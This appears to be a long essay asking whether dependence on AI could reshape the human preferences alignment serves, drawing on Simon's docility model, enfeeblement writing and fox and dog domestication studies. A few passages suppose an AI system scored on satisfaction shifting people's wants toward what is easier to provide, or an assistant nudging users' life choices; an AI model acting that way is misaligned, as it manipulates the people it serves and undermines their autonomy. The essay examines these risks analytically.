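# Could dependence on AI reshape the human preferences that alignment aims to serve?

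## The question and the argument behind it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, or at least what they would approve of on reflection. Researchers mostly worry about conveying those preferences accurately. People describe what they want badly, training picks up something close but different, and a capable system then pursues the wrong goal very efficiently. Researchers usually take the preferences themselves as given. That simplification is reasonable for a tool someone uses for an afternoon, but less obviously so for systems that people, and their children after them, may rely on for most of their lives. Long reliance could change what people want, and in particular they might come to prefer being guided and provided for. Writers have compared this prospect to domestication, the process that turned wolves into dogs. If the comparison holds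 even loosely, an AI system that faithfully served human preferences would be serving preferences that reliance on AI had helped to form.

### What an AI system serves

An alignment target is what the builders of an AI system intend it to serve. It might be a person's stated preferences, their considered preferences (what they would want if they knew the facts and had thought it over), or a set of norms such as the rules of medical practice. These targets can differ even in ordinary cases. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter to a bereaved friend has a stated preference for a finished letter, but on reflection they might prefer to find their own words, with some help.

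Developers now rely heavily on people's preferences. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, summarises a history by the writer Brian Christian in which developers first coded behaviour by hand, then designed rewards, then had systems learn from demonstrations, and then from human judgements about which output is better. In this last method, people compare answers and training pushes the system towards the kind they pick. Those people have particular upbringings and habits, and they make their choices at a particular time.

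A preference is a disposition to want one thing, or to rank it above another, and it is distinct from the ability to get that thing. A driver who has used satellite navigation for years may lose the ability to cross town without it, and may very much wish to have it back. Another driver could still manage with a map but would rather never have to, which is a changed preference with the ability intact. The difference matters a great deal for alignment, because losing an ability doesn't change what people want, and what they want is the target. People who cannot run their own affairs but still want to will complain, and a system that serves their wants has a reason to teach them. If they stop wanting to, they won't complain, and the system can do well by every measure of satisfaction without teaching them.

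### How reliance could change people

Domestication works by selection, which nobody has to intend. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) sets out the conditions for selection among AI systems: model lineages replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing resources. Among people, selection requires that some accept direction more readily than others, that this difference passes to whoever comes next, and that one group leaves more successors. All three conditions have to hold. If readiness to accept direction made no difference to how many children people had, the genes behind it would become more or less common only by chance.

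To illustrate the pace, suppose half of a population has the disposition, those people have 1% more children than the rest, and every child takes after its parents. The ratio of people with the disposition to people without it then grows by 1% each generation. After one generation, the share with the disposition is about 50.25%. After a hundred generations, which is 2,500 years or more, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 to 1, and the share is 73%.

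Selection can also work on culture, where practices and values spread because people copy some more than others. This can be faster than genetic selection because copying doesn't require a new generation. With the same 1% advantage and one round of copying a year, the shift that took 2,500 years through genes takes a century. Culture can in turn change which genes spread, a process biologists call gene-culture coevolution.

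People's wants can also change within a single life, without any selection. What surrounds people in childhood, and what they get used to later, partly shapes what they want. A child who has always had a patient adviser to hand may never acquire a taste for working things out alone, even if that taste would not have reduced how many children they later had or how many people imitated them. Such a change could appear within years, and it might disappear as quickly if the next children grew up differently.

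### The argument

Put as premises, the worry runs like this:

1. People will rely on AI for much of what they now do, and will do so for a long time.
2. Under such reliance, people disposed to accept direction leave more offspring, or win more imitators, or simply grow up that way.
3. This changes what people want, and not only what they can do.
4. Some of the changed wants have a weaker claim to guide AI.
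5. A system that serves preferences as it finds them will treat the changed wants as authoritative, and may help to produce them.

So preferences read off at a given date are not, alone, a safe target for alignment.

The word "alone" limits the conclusion considerably. The premises imply only that a snapshot of people's present wants needs to be supplemented, and they do not specify with what. They do not imply that those wants count for nothing or that an AI system should overrule people.

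Premise 2 lists three routes, and the argument needs only one of them, so it could still hold if the genetic route failed completely. That failure would weaken the comparison with domestication much more, since breeding changes animals through their genes. Premise 3 separates this worry from the more familiar one about people losing skills. Someone could accept that reliance on AI will leave people less capable and still reject the conclusion, because they think people will go on wanting what they always wanted.

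Premise 4 moves the argument from predicting what people will want to judging how much authority those wants have, and no survey or genetic study could establish it. Education, religion, marriage and moving abroad all change what people want, and hardly anybody distrusts the resulting wants for that reason. Anyone who accepts the premise needs to explain which changes weaken a want's authority, and why.

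On the milder reading of premise 5, an AI system just acts on whatever preferences people have, while on the stronger reading it also changes those preferences. If designers score a system on how satisfied people are, it can raise its score by giving people what they want or by shifting their wants towards things that are easier to provide.

### How widely people use AI

User counts bear on premise 1, and they are rising quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT. By early December the figure was above 1.2 billion, with over 100 million paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese technology site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If each user is one person, about a seventh of humanity uses a single company's product in a given week.

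American surveys give more detail, though their estimates differ. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a national poll from Elon University, found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years before, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). The difference in wording may account for some of the gap. Frequency of use is probably a better guide to reliance, and it has risen most steeply. The share of adults using AI at least six days a week went from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, which analyses polling by the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos.

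Frequent use does not by itself show reliance. The Elon poll offers more direct evidence, as 39% of users feel they are growing overly dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. The part of the premise about "a long time" is a forecast, which no survey covers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so even its earliest users have had it for only four years.

### Earlier versions of the idea

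The comparison with domestic animals is older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines* predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The letter is half-joking, but it makes an argument. Butler wrote that usefulness to people drives the development of machines as natural selection drives that of animals and plants, and that it would in time make machines the superior race. He expected machines to still treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed and repair them and to help produce new ones, and he thought people would probably be better off domesticated than wild. He nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine, and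 added that if this is impossible, people are already "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

In the letter, selection acts on the machines. Butler put people in the position of horses and dogs but described no process that would adapt them to it, as breeding adapted dogs. An 1865 article in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his newspaper articles, comes closer to describing one. In it, Butler treats tools as extra limbs and supposes that carrying a stick over millions of years changed the human body until it stood upright. The tool in that account does change its user, but it makes the user more capable.

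Lo and Zhao build a mathematical model of Butler's hope that machines which depend on people will be kind to them. In the model, AI lineages that spend resources on helping people can survive competition, provided that people single them out for rescue after failures and that the lineages still need rescuing. Most of the evolution is among the AIs. The one human behaviour that evolves is judging AI systems and directing help to the ones that deserve it. When everyone shares the benefits of this work equally, people who skip it do better than people who do it, so it dies out. In that case, people stop checking on machines because checking puts them at a disadvantage, not because they want to be led.

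*The Machine Stops*, a story by E. M. Forster (1909), imagines people changing to suit the machine. They live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation at the press of a button. The authorities deliberately select against physical strength. They destroy infants who promise to be strong, and a committee refuses a restless young man named Kuno permission to become a father because he was "not a type that the Machine desired to hand on". The authorities had sent another man to Sumatra to have children, and on his journey home his arm muscles fail and he drops a book. The culture also adapts to the Machine. A celebrated lecturer warns audiences against first-hand ideas, and people begin to worship the Machine openly. Kuno's mother, Vashti, changes within her own lifetime. She complains about a sighing noise in her music, and when it isn't repaired,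 she eventually hears it as part of the melody.

Forster also saw the difference between wanting to do something and being able to do it. Early in the story, Vashti opens her room, looks at the tunnel outside and shrinks back. A car would come if she called it, and only her horror of direct experience keeps her from leaving. The story is fiction, and a committee directs the breeding in it, which premise 2 does not require.

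The closest idea in writing on AI risk is called enfeeblement. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as people gradually losing the knowledge they need to maintain their own civilisation, until they become, in a phrase that Rousse quotes, "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies the word to any scenario in which assistance or interference from AI leaves people physically or mentally weaker. To catch a decline early, it proposes tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. None of these measures covers preferences, so a population could keep up its scores on all of them while coming to prefer being directed, and the monitoring would not detect the change.

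*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains enfeeblement as the sum of countless small decisions to delegate, each sensible by itself. Delegating weakens people's skills, confidence and judgement, which leads them to delegate more. The idea has since become a standard entry in catalogues of AI risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, has one heading for overreliance on AI and another for loss of human agency. The second includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

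None of this requires the AI to behave badly. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people would lose their autonomy even if AI acted in humanity's best interests, because once the system chooses better than they do, choosing for themselves only gets them worse results. This agrees with the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that human influence over society shrinks in small steps as AI takes on more of society's work.

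Rousse extends the worry from abilities to wants. On this account, people risk losing the capacity to care about things, and with it the capacity to be moved by what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called higher-order desires, which are what people want to want, as opposed to what they want at the moment. Rousse argues that people form their values by noticing that something matters, finding words for it and committing themselves to it before they know how it will turn out, so a system can't find those values already complete inside them. A system that serves revealed preferences, the wants it infers from people's choices, can remove the occasions for forming values by settling each matter in advance. Rousse expects the people it serves to grow passive and uninterested.

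## Docility, tameness and dependence told apart

When people compare reliance on AI with domestication, they tend to mean several changes at once. A domestic animal is calm around people and does what they teach it. It would fare badly if its owner disappeared, and as far as anyone can tell, it would rather stay with its owner. These are four separate properties, and finding one in a population doesn't establish the others.

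Tameness means having little fear of those one lives with and little reactive aggression towards them. Reactive aggression is an immediate, heated response to a threat or frustration, as opposed to planned aggression. Docility is readiness to accept instruction and influence from others without checking each piece. Dependence means being unable to do well without some support. A preference for dependence is wanting to be guided or provided for even when one could act for oneself.

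The terms are easily confused because biologists who study domestication often use "docility" to mean tameness. *Dogs, but Not Wolves, Lose Their Sensitivity Toward Novelty With Age* equates the two, and *Domestication of the Dromedary Revisited and Its Consequences for Legislation* defines docility as reduced fear of humans. Tameness itself has no settled definition. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* notes that some researchers look for less aggression and others for weaker reactions to stress of any kind. Docility as readiness to learn comes from a different field. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), Herbert Simon used the word in its dictionary sense, "disposed to be taught", and applied it to people.

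### Cases that separate them

The working elephants of Myanmar are tame but largely fend for themselves. Handlers tame the calves at four or five years old, over about a month, until they tolerate people and accept a rider, according to *Investigating changes within the handling system of the largest semi-captive population*. The adults haul timber for at most five to eight hours a day. At night they go into the forest unsupervised, find their own food, and mate with each other or with wild elephants, as *Handler familiarity helps to improve working performance during novel situations* describes. The state timber enterprise that owns them provides monthly veterinary inspections but little food beyond occasional fruit, salt and rice. If the handlers left, most of the elephants could probably still feed themselves. They also haven't been bred for tameness. *The Australian dingo* calls an animal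 domesticated only if people have substantial influence over its reproduction, and quotes the geographer Jared Diamond's description of work elephants as "just tamed wild individuals".

Tame animals also differ in how readily they learn. *Natural Born Detourers*, a study of dogs, found that a breed's ancestry affects how well its members learn from others how to get around an obstacle. A quick learner can also be aggressive: a guard dog may master its commands in a few sessions and still attack a stranger who startles it. *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament* treats trainability and temperament as different traits. Similarly, an apprentice can learn everything the master teaches and still have a violent temper.

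The two parts of tameness, low aggression and low fear, can occur separately. In *Genetic testing of dogs predicts problem behaviors in clinical and nonclinical samples*, competitive dogs showed more aggression than others towards dogs they knew, but less fear of people and of unfamiliar dogs.

Someone can depend completely on glasses for driving and reading without wanting the optician to control their life. They don't need to be docile either, because they can see for themselves whether the lenses work. A tiger in a zoo depends on its keepers for every meal, but it is neither tame nor teachable in any useful sense.

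Someone can prefer dependence without being dependent. A surveyor who could run a firm might still prefer a job in which a manager sets each day's tasks. If the job ended, the surveyor would set up alone and do well, but would wish somebody else made the decisions. The surveyor might also check every instruction and dispute many of them, so preferring dependence doesn't require docility. Docility often reduces dependence. A law student who trusts the textbooks for three years becomes able to practise without a teacher, while a student who disputes every page might not.

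Of the four, a preference for dependence most directly changes what people would ask of an AI system. We can't conclude from foxes bred for tameness that people will develop such a preference. Docility matters less directly, because it affects how easily people pick up new wants from whoever teaches them. It is also the one with a worked-out account of why evolution would favour it in humans.

### Simon's model

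Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, devised the model to explain altruism. In it, a person's fitness is their expected number of children, and altruism is behaviour that raises other people's fitness while lowering one's own. Giving away money doesn't count as altruism unless the giver has fewer children as a result.

It seems that altruism should die out if it runs in families, because altruists have fewer children on average than selfish people. Let X be the number of children a person would have if nobody behaved altruistically. An altruist gives up c children and adds b children, spread at random across the population. If a share p of the population are altruists, each altruist has X − c + bp children on average, while each selfish person has X + bp. Selfish people therefore average c more children, whatever the value of p.

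Simon instead assumes that people learn most of what they know from others, and that some people, whom he calls docile, are better at this because they absorb more or resist less. They learn skills and also "proper behaviors", by which Simon means goals, values and attitudes that win support from other people. What they learn gives docile people d extra children, for a total of X + d, while everyone else has X.

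Some of what a society teaches, however, harms the learner and helps everyone else. Docile people accept these teachings along with the rest. They now have X + d − c + b(c)p children, and the others have X + b(c)p. The benefit is now b(c) because it depends on the size of the sacrifice, c, that the society asks for. Everyone receives b(c)p whether or not they contribute, so docile people have d − c more children than the others. As long as d exceeds c, docility spreads, and altruism spreads with it.

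Simon gives no figures, so the following ones are only illustrative. Let X be 2 and let half the population be docile (or, in the first row, altruistic). Let b(c) be the square root of c, so that extra sacrifice brings diminishing returns, as Simon assumes.

| Case | d | c | Children of docile or altruistic people | Children of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism without docility | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
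| Docility, with nothing costly taught | 0.5 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Docility, with a moderate sacrifice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Docility, with a heavy sacrifice | 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.26 | 2.40 |

With a moderate sacrifice, docile people still have a quarter of a child more than others on average. If every child takes after its parents, their share of the population grows from 50% to about 74% in ten generations. That is fast by evolutionary standards, but only because the invented gap is large. With a heavy sacrifice, c is larger than d, so docile people have fewer children than others, even though the population as a whole still has more than it would if nobody made the sacrifice.

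Simon also works out how much sacrifice a society should demand. To maximise its immediate growth, it should raise c until one more unit of sacrifice brings one unit of benefit, which in this example is at c = 0.25. To increase the number of docile people as fast as possible, it should demand much less at first, because most of the benefit goes to others while docile people are few. The best c is then where p times the marginal benefit equals 1. In the example, that is 0.01 when a fifth of people are docile, about 0.06 when half are, and 0.25 when everyone is. Simon doesn't suppose that anyone calculates this. Societies that happen to teach useful sacrifices grow faster than those that don't.

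Taken literally, the docility model implies that everyone ends up docile. Secchi (2005), in *Altruism and Selfish Behavior. The Docility Model Revisited*, objects to this and builds a version in which selfish people persist, which is closer to what we observe.

### Why people don't keep the benefit and refuse the cost

Simon argues that people don't just learn the skills and skip the sacrifices, as a shrewd person would, because they usually can't tell which is which. Their rationality is bounded, so they don't have the time or knowledge to work out the consequences of everything they hear. Many people believe that less cholesterol would be good for them without having read the medical evidence or being able to judge it. They also avoid hot stoves they have never touched. Someone who insisted on evaluating every such belief would lose much of the value of learning from others, which is not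 having to find everything out for themselves. Guilt and shame also make people accept sacrifices they do recognise.

This is why Simon calls c a "tax" on the gains from docility. Society takes c out of gains that its own teaching produced, and the learner has no practical way to get those gains without giving up c. The tax has a limit, because if it exceeds the gains, docile people leave fewer descendants than others and fewer people remain to be taxed.

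The argument is easier to test if the effort of checking has its own symbol, k, which Simon doesn't give it. Suppose a few discerning people learn everything useful but refuse the sacrifices, and the effort of telling the two apart leaves them with k fewer children. They have X + d − k + b(c)p children, which is more than docile people have whenever k is less than c. In the example with a moderate sacrifice, docile people have 2.5 children, while discerning people have 2.65 if k is 0.1 and 2.35 if k is 0.4. In these terms, bounded rationality is the claim that k is generally larger than the tax, c.

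In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, Gintis (2003) gives two reasons why evolution might not bring k down. He uses a version of Simon's theory with an explicit gene that lets its carriers internalise norms, that is, follow them for their own sake. Costly norms then "hitchhike" on useful ones. Gintis argues that a mutation that let people spot the costly norms is unlikely, because no outward feature distinguishes them. And if people did become immune to one costly norm, others would take its place.

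André and Morin (2011), in *Questioning the cultural evolution of altruism*, argue that theories of this sort only move the problem. Genetic selection should act against people who copy sacrifices indiscriminately, just as it acts against sacrifice, so culture can sustain altruism only where people's ways of learning are badly adapted. Morin (2013), in *Why culture evolves without being an inheritance system*, says the hypothesis depends on whether people fail to select and transform what they learn. Secchi and Bardone (2009), in *Super-docility in organizations*, are more sympathetic to Simon but also suggest that docile people modify information before they pass it on.

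Both sides may be right about different lessons. The critics' case is strong when people can soon tell that advice was bad, and a good deal weaker when they can't. *On docility* (McMillan, 2016) recounts that Simon had used the word docility long before, in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, and had taken it from the psychologist Edward Tolman. There it meant a stage of inquiry followed by a stage of adaptation, in which people observe the results of their actions and adjust. One of Simon's examples was a man learning to operate an overhead crane, who starts by asking a skilled operator what the levers do. If the answer is wrong, he finds out soon after he starts using the crane. Advice about diet, careers or when to have children may take decades to prove wrong, and by then the person has usually passed it on.

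### If AI does much of the teaching

Simon's article does not discuss AI, so what follows extends the model beyond what Simon claimed. If AI systems became a main source of instruction, taking over part of what parents, teachers and books now do, two of the model's quantities could change.

The first is d, the gain from accepting instruction. A patient adviser who knows a lot about medicine and law could make it much more valuable to be someone who takes advice. But d is the difference between docile people and the rest, and many AI services would help both equally. A system that simply files someone's taxes does as much for a stubborn user as for a teachable one. In the model, that raises X, which cancels, so docility gains no advantage, though the service may still make people dependent. Only AI that instructs people, rather than providing for them, adds to the selection Simon described.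 Even then, d is measured in children, so advice that makes people healthier and richer doesn't change d unless they also have larger families.

The second quantity, c, depends in Simon's model on what a society regards as proper behaviour, which many people influence but nobody controls. When the advice comes from an AI system, whoever shapes that advice has some influence over c. This could be the developer who decides which behaviour to reward in training, a government that regulates the product, or an advertiser who pays for a place in the answers. They could raise c without intending anyone to make a sacrifice. For example, if an assistant learned that ambitious users like encouragement to put their careers first, and so encouraged many of them to postpone having children, it would raise c in Simon's sense.

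In Simon's model, docility can spread even when the sacrifices docile people make help nobody, because the benefit to others, b(c), cancels when the two groups are compared. Suppose better instruction raises d to 0.9, while following the advice leads docile people to have 0.6 fewer children and benefits nobody in the population. Docile people then have 2.3 children and the others 2.0. Both groups have fewer children than with the moderate sacrifice in the table, yet docility spreads faster because the gap between them has widened from 0.25 to 0.3. A growing readiness to take advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice is good for the people taking it.

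Gintis finds the same gap in the theory and fills it with competition between groups. Once the capacity to internalise norms is universal, nothing inside a group prevents harmful norms from spreading, as long as the harm is not too great. But in Gintis's simulations of 256 groups, harmful norms vanished because groups with better norms grew faster. This selection was possible because the groups began with different norms. If the same few AI systems advised most of the world, societies would differ less, and this safeguard would probably weaken.

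Any teacher's influence has limits. Simon ends with the attempts by China and the Soviet Union to create a "new man". Both states controlled schools and newspapers for decades, but eventually acknowledged that the attempts had not worked. Gintis suggests that some norms fail because people see that those who ignore the norms do better, and copy those people. AI could also make checking easier, since a user can ask a second system to criticise the first one's advice. That lowers k only if the second system has different faults, and a user who trusts its verdict without checking is being docile towards the second system.

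Docility also does not produce a preference for dependence by itself. A docile child whose teachers value independence learns to value it too. Docile people would learn to prefer dependence only if their advisers taught them to, deliberately or by example, and the model gives no reason to expect every adviser to do so. It implies only that docile people would have trouble noticing and refusing such teaching.

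All of this assumes that social organisations know better than individuals, an assumption that Knudsen (2002), in *Simon's Selection Theory*, identifies as critical. If society's teaching were worse than people's own judgement, d would be negative and docility would die out even without any tax. Knudsen doesn't treat this as fatal, and suggests how to justify the assumption within the model. Simon's article offers some support for it, since societies that taught their members badly would have grown more slowly than their neighbours.

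When the adviser is an AI, the assumption is that a particular product's advice serves its users better than their own judgement would. This claim lacks the historical support that traditions have. Few traditions survive for centuries if they ruin everyone who follows them, but chatbots have been widely used for only four years, and developers don't choose between versions by how users' families turn out. However, researchers can test an AI system in ways they could never test a tradition, for example by giving its medical advice to one group of patients and not to another, then comparing the results. For questions about means, such as which treatment works, the assumption may well be true already in many cases, and trials can show where.

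Questions about ends are harder to test, because a trial needs an agreed measure of success. Whether a person would do better to want more guidance or less depends on what counts as doing better, and the adviser may change the person's own view of that. Simon's docile learners take in goals and values from the same sources as their skills. Once they have found an adviser reliable about medicines, they have little reason to become suspicious when it advises them on how to live.

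## What domestication changed in other species

Simon's model shows how readiness to learn might spread among people. We can learn more about tameness and dependence from domestication, which biologists can study directly because it has already happened to a few dozen species.

### Domestication without a breeder

Many definitions of domestication require people to control an animal's feeding, safety and breeding. That fits a dairy herd, but at least three-quarters of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement. They define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that human activity creates, and they call a population domestic if it couldn't sustain itself anywhere else. Nobody has to intend the change or benefit from it. Bed bugs are probably domestic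 by this test, because they live only in human buildings. Horses are not, since herds can maintain their numbers in the wild. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* instead favours a definition based on the selection pressures of life under human supervision.

Under the newer definition, a population is domestic if it needs people, and that need can arise or disappear without any change in the animals. Honey bees nest in hollow trees and in buildings. If people felled the trees and the bees found no other natural site, they would need buildings to survive, even though their genes had not changed. Lord and colleagues found no cat population in Europe or Asia that sustains itself away from people, but in Australia, where cats lack their natural competitors, some live in remote desert.

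One way animals become domestic is through deliberate breeding, in which people choose the parents. The other main way, which biologists call the commensal route, begins when animals move near people for food. Chickens began this way, when dry rice farming attracted wild junglefowl. People didn't start eating the birds regularly until more than 500 years later.

Dogs may have begun in the same way. Imagine two wolves feeding on a camp's rubbish. One runs when a person comes within a hundred metres, and the other waits until the person is twenty metres away. The second wolf eats more and probably raises more pups. If its boldness is partly inherited, the next generation will be a little bolder on average. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) counts this shorter flight distance among the essential adaptations to life around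 people, along with breeding close to them and eating the food they make available.

Captivity can also select for calm animals without the keepers intending it, because frightened animals breed badly in cages. In *Early Canid Domestication*, Trut (1999) reports that of 50 river otters caught in the wild, only eight, all of them weakly defensive, contributed to the next generation.

### The fox experiment

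In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia. He wanted to explain why traits such as floppy ears, patchy coats and shorter faces seem to recur in domestic mammals, a pattern called the domestication syndrome. He suspected that all these traits resulted from selection for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who joined at the start, led the work after his death.

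The team tested each pup monthly from one month old by offering it food while trying to stroke it, then graded it at seven or eight months. The lowest class fled or bit, the middle class put up with handling, and the top class wagged their tails and whined at people. Typically only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females went on to breed. The foxes had no training and little human contact, so they had few chances to learn tameness. The team also swapped newborns and transplanted embryos between tame and wary mothers, and estimated from the results that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people.

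By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the team added a higher grade, the "elite", for animals that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Elite foxes made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that their share was 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

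A standard formula from animal breeding shows why the foxes changed so quickly. The expected change per generation is the heritable share of the variation multiplied by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that the team bred from the tamest 10%. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top 10% average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so with a heritable share of 35%, each generation would shift by about 0.6 standard deviations. At this rate, the average fox would be tamer than 99% of the founding population after four generations. The estimate is rough, but few wild populations face selection nearly as strong.

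The tame foxes' resting levels of stress hormones also fell to about half those of ordinary farm foxes after twelve generations, and had halved again by the thirtieth. Their pups began to fear unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later, rather than at six weeks like ordinary pups, which gave them longer to bond with people. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. Frequencies collected by Lord and colleagues show that most of these outward traits stayed uncommon.

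| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

### The challenge to the experiment

Lord and colleagues trace Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeding began in the 1880s, although popular accounts often say he started with wild foxes. A Canadian promoter sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928, and geneticists who later tested 24 of the experiment's foxes found that all had maternal ancestry from Canada. Photographs from the 1920s show Canadian farm foxes at ease with people. Breeders there had selected for white markings, and some adults had floppy ears. These traits were therefore in the population before Belyaev began selecting.

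There are also statistical problems. Both the tame and the unselected lines descend from few animals, so chance alone could make their gene frequencies differ widely. And if selection for tameness caused the white patches, the tamer foxes within the tame line should be more likely to have them, but nobody has shown this. Skull measurements also support the critics. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found, in small samples, that ordinary farm foxes differ more from wild foxes than from the tame line.

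In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues concede some of the critics' historical points but argue that their criteria are too strict and exclude traits that nearly all domestic animals share. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also disputes the critics' evaluation. Trut had already said in her own article that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, and that some of the novel traits occurred on commercial farms, though at most a tenth as often. This seems a fair defence, since a trait can exist in the founders and still become more common through selection. But showing that selection was responsible would require the missing comparison between individuals.

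Lord and colleagues dispute claims about the foxes' ears, tails and coats, but they accept that the foxes' behaviour changed and that the change is heritable. They think the change was fast because the farm population already contained friendly foxes for selection to act on.

### Why the traits might go together

The neural crest hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how selection for tameness could alter an animal's appearance. The neural crest is a group of cells in the early embryo that migrate and help to form the face, the ear cartilage, the pigment in the coat and the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. If calm animals are calm partly because fewer of these cells reach the adrenal glands, then breeding from them favours embryos with fewer of the cells everywhere. White patches and soft ears would be side effects. The hypothesis fits one observation in the foxes. In those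 with a gene called *Star*, the cells that will produce pigment reach parts of the skin about two days late, which may be why those parts stay white. In rats bred for tameness, however, white spotting and tameness were not inherited together.

*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a rival account. In the wild, males compete for mates and females choose among them. Domestication disrupts both processes, and also changes the food supply and the danger from predators. Features that once helped males win fights stop being useful in one species after another. On this view, domestic animals resemble each other because their circumstances changed in similar ways, so no single mechanism in the embryo has to connect the traits.

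If one mechanism connected the traits, they should vary together, so that the tamest dogs tend to have the floppiest ears and the most white fur. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, cite a large study of dogs by Hansen Wheat and others that looked for such a pattern between body and behaviour and didn't find one. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* likewise reports that a dog's coat pigmentation does not predict its level of the stress hormone cortisol. These results are evidence against a single mechanism, but they aren't decisive, because breeders have changed modern dogs so much that they could have broken a link that once existed. Critics of the syndrome object when others use modern breeds as evidence for it, and the same caution should apply to evidence against it.

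Most domestic mammals have only some of the traits associated with domestication, as *The taming of the neural crest* points out, and only dogs have all of them. So a smaller brain or a shorter face in some population would be very weak evidence of whether its members had become tamer, and even weaker evidence of what they wanted.

### Do dogs prefer to be helped?

In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and colleagues in Budapest published an experiment that seemed to show domestication had given dogs something like a preference for help. According to Science News Explores' *Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test*, they taught nine dogs and nine hand-raised wolves to open a box for a treat, then gave them a box that wouldn't open. The dogs looked round at a person sooner and for longer, while the wolves kept trying. Many researchers took the look as a request for help.

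Later experiments suggest that dogs mainly give up sooner. Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *The role of domestication and experience in 'looking back' towards humans*, tested 15 wolves and 14 dogs raised in the same way at a research centre in Austria, together with 19 pet dogs in Vienna and 11 street dogs in India. Each animal got food from under an upturned container three times. The experimenters then screwed the container to its board and gave the animal three minutes. All 44 dogs looked at a person, and so did 11 of the wolves. Three of the four wolves that never looked spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds working on the container, whereas the dog groups averaged 46 to 61 seconds. The wolves that looked at a person did so for less time than the dogs, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how long each animal had kept trying.

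In *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*, Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues (2018) gave 12 wolves and 17 dogs, again raised alike, a ball and later a pipe, each containing meat the animals could smell but not reach. No person was present. The wolves still tried for longer, so the dogs can't have stopped only because they expected someone beside them to help. Rao and colleagues think the difference comes from how the two animals feed. Wolves fail in at least half of their hunts and would starve if they gave up easily, whereas a scavenging dog that can't get food from one piece of rubbish can move on to the next.

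*Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?* by Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020) comes closest to testing for a preference for dependence. A dog that would rather be helped should try less hard when a possible helper is present. The researchers gave 20 pet dogs three containers they could move and one they couldn't. Each dog did this with a person in the room, with a life-size cardboard figure of a person, with a plain sheet of cardboard, and alone. The dogs spent about as long on the fixed container in every condition. Free-ranging dogs in Morocco, which had no experience of people helping them get food, tried for about as long as the pets when a person was there (an average of 43 seconds, compared with 53 for the pets). Lazzaroni and colleagues conclude that dogs look at people because they have given up and a person is the most noticeable thing around.

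This is good evidence against the help-seeking account, but the setting may have hidden a preference for help. The person was a stranger looking at her phone, and the dog's owner was in another room, so a dog that wanted help had little reason to expect any. *Synchronous citizen science with dogs* cites an earlier laboratory experiment in which dogs looked more at attentive owners than inattentive ones, which is easier to explain if the dogs were asking for something.

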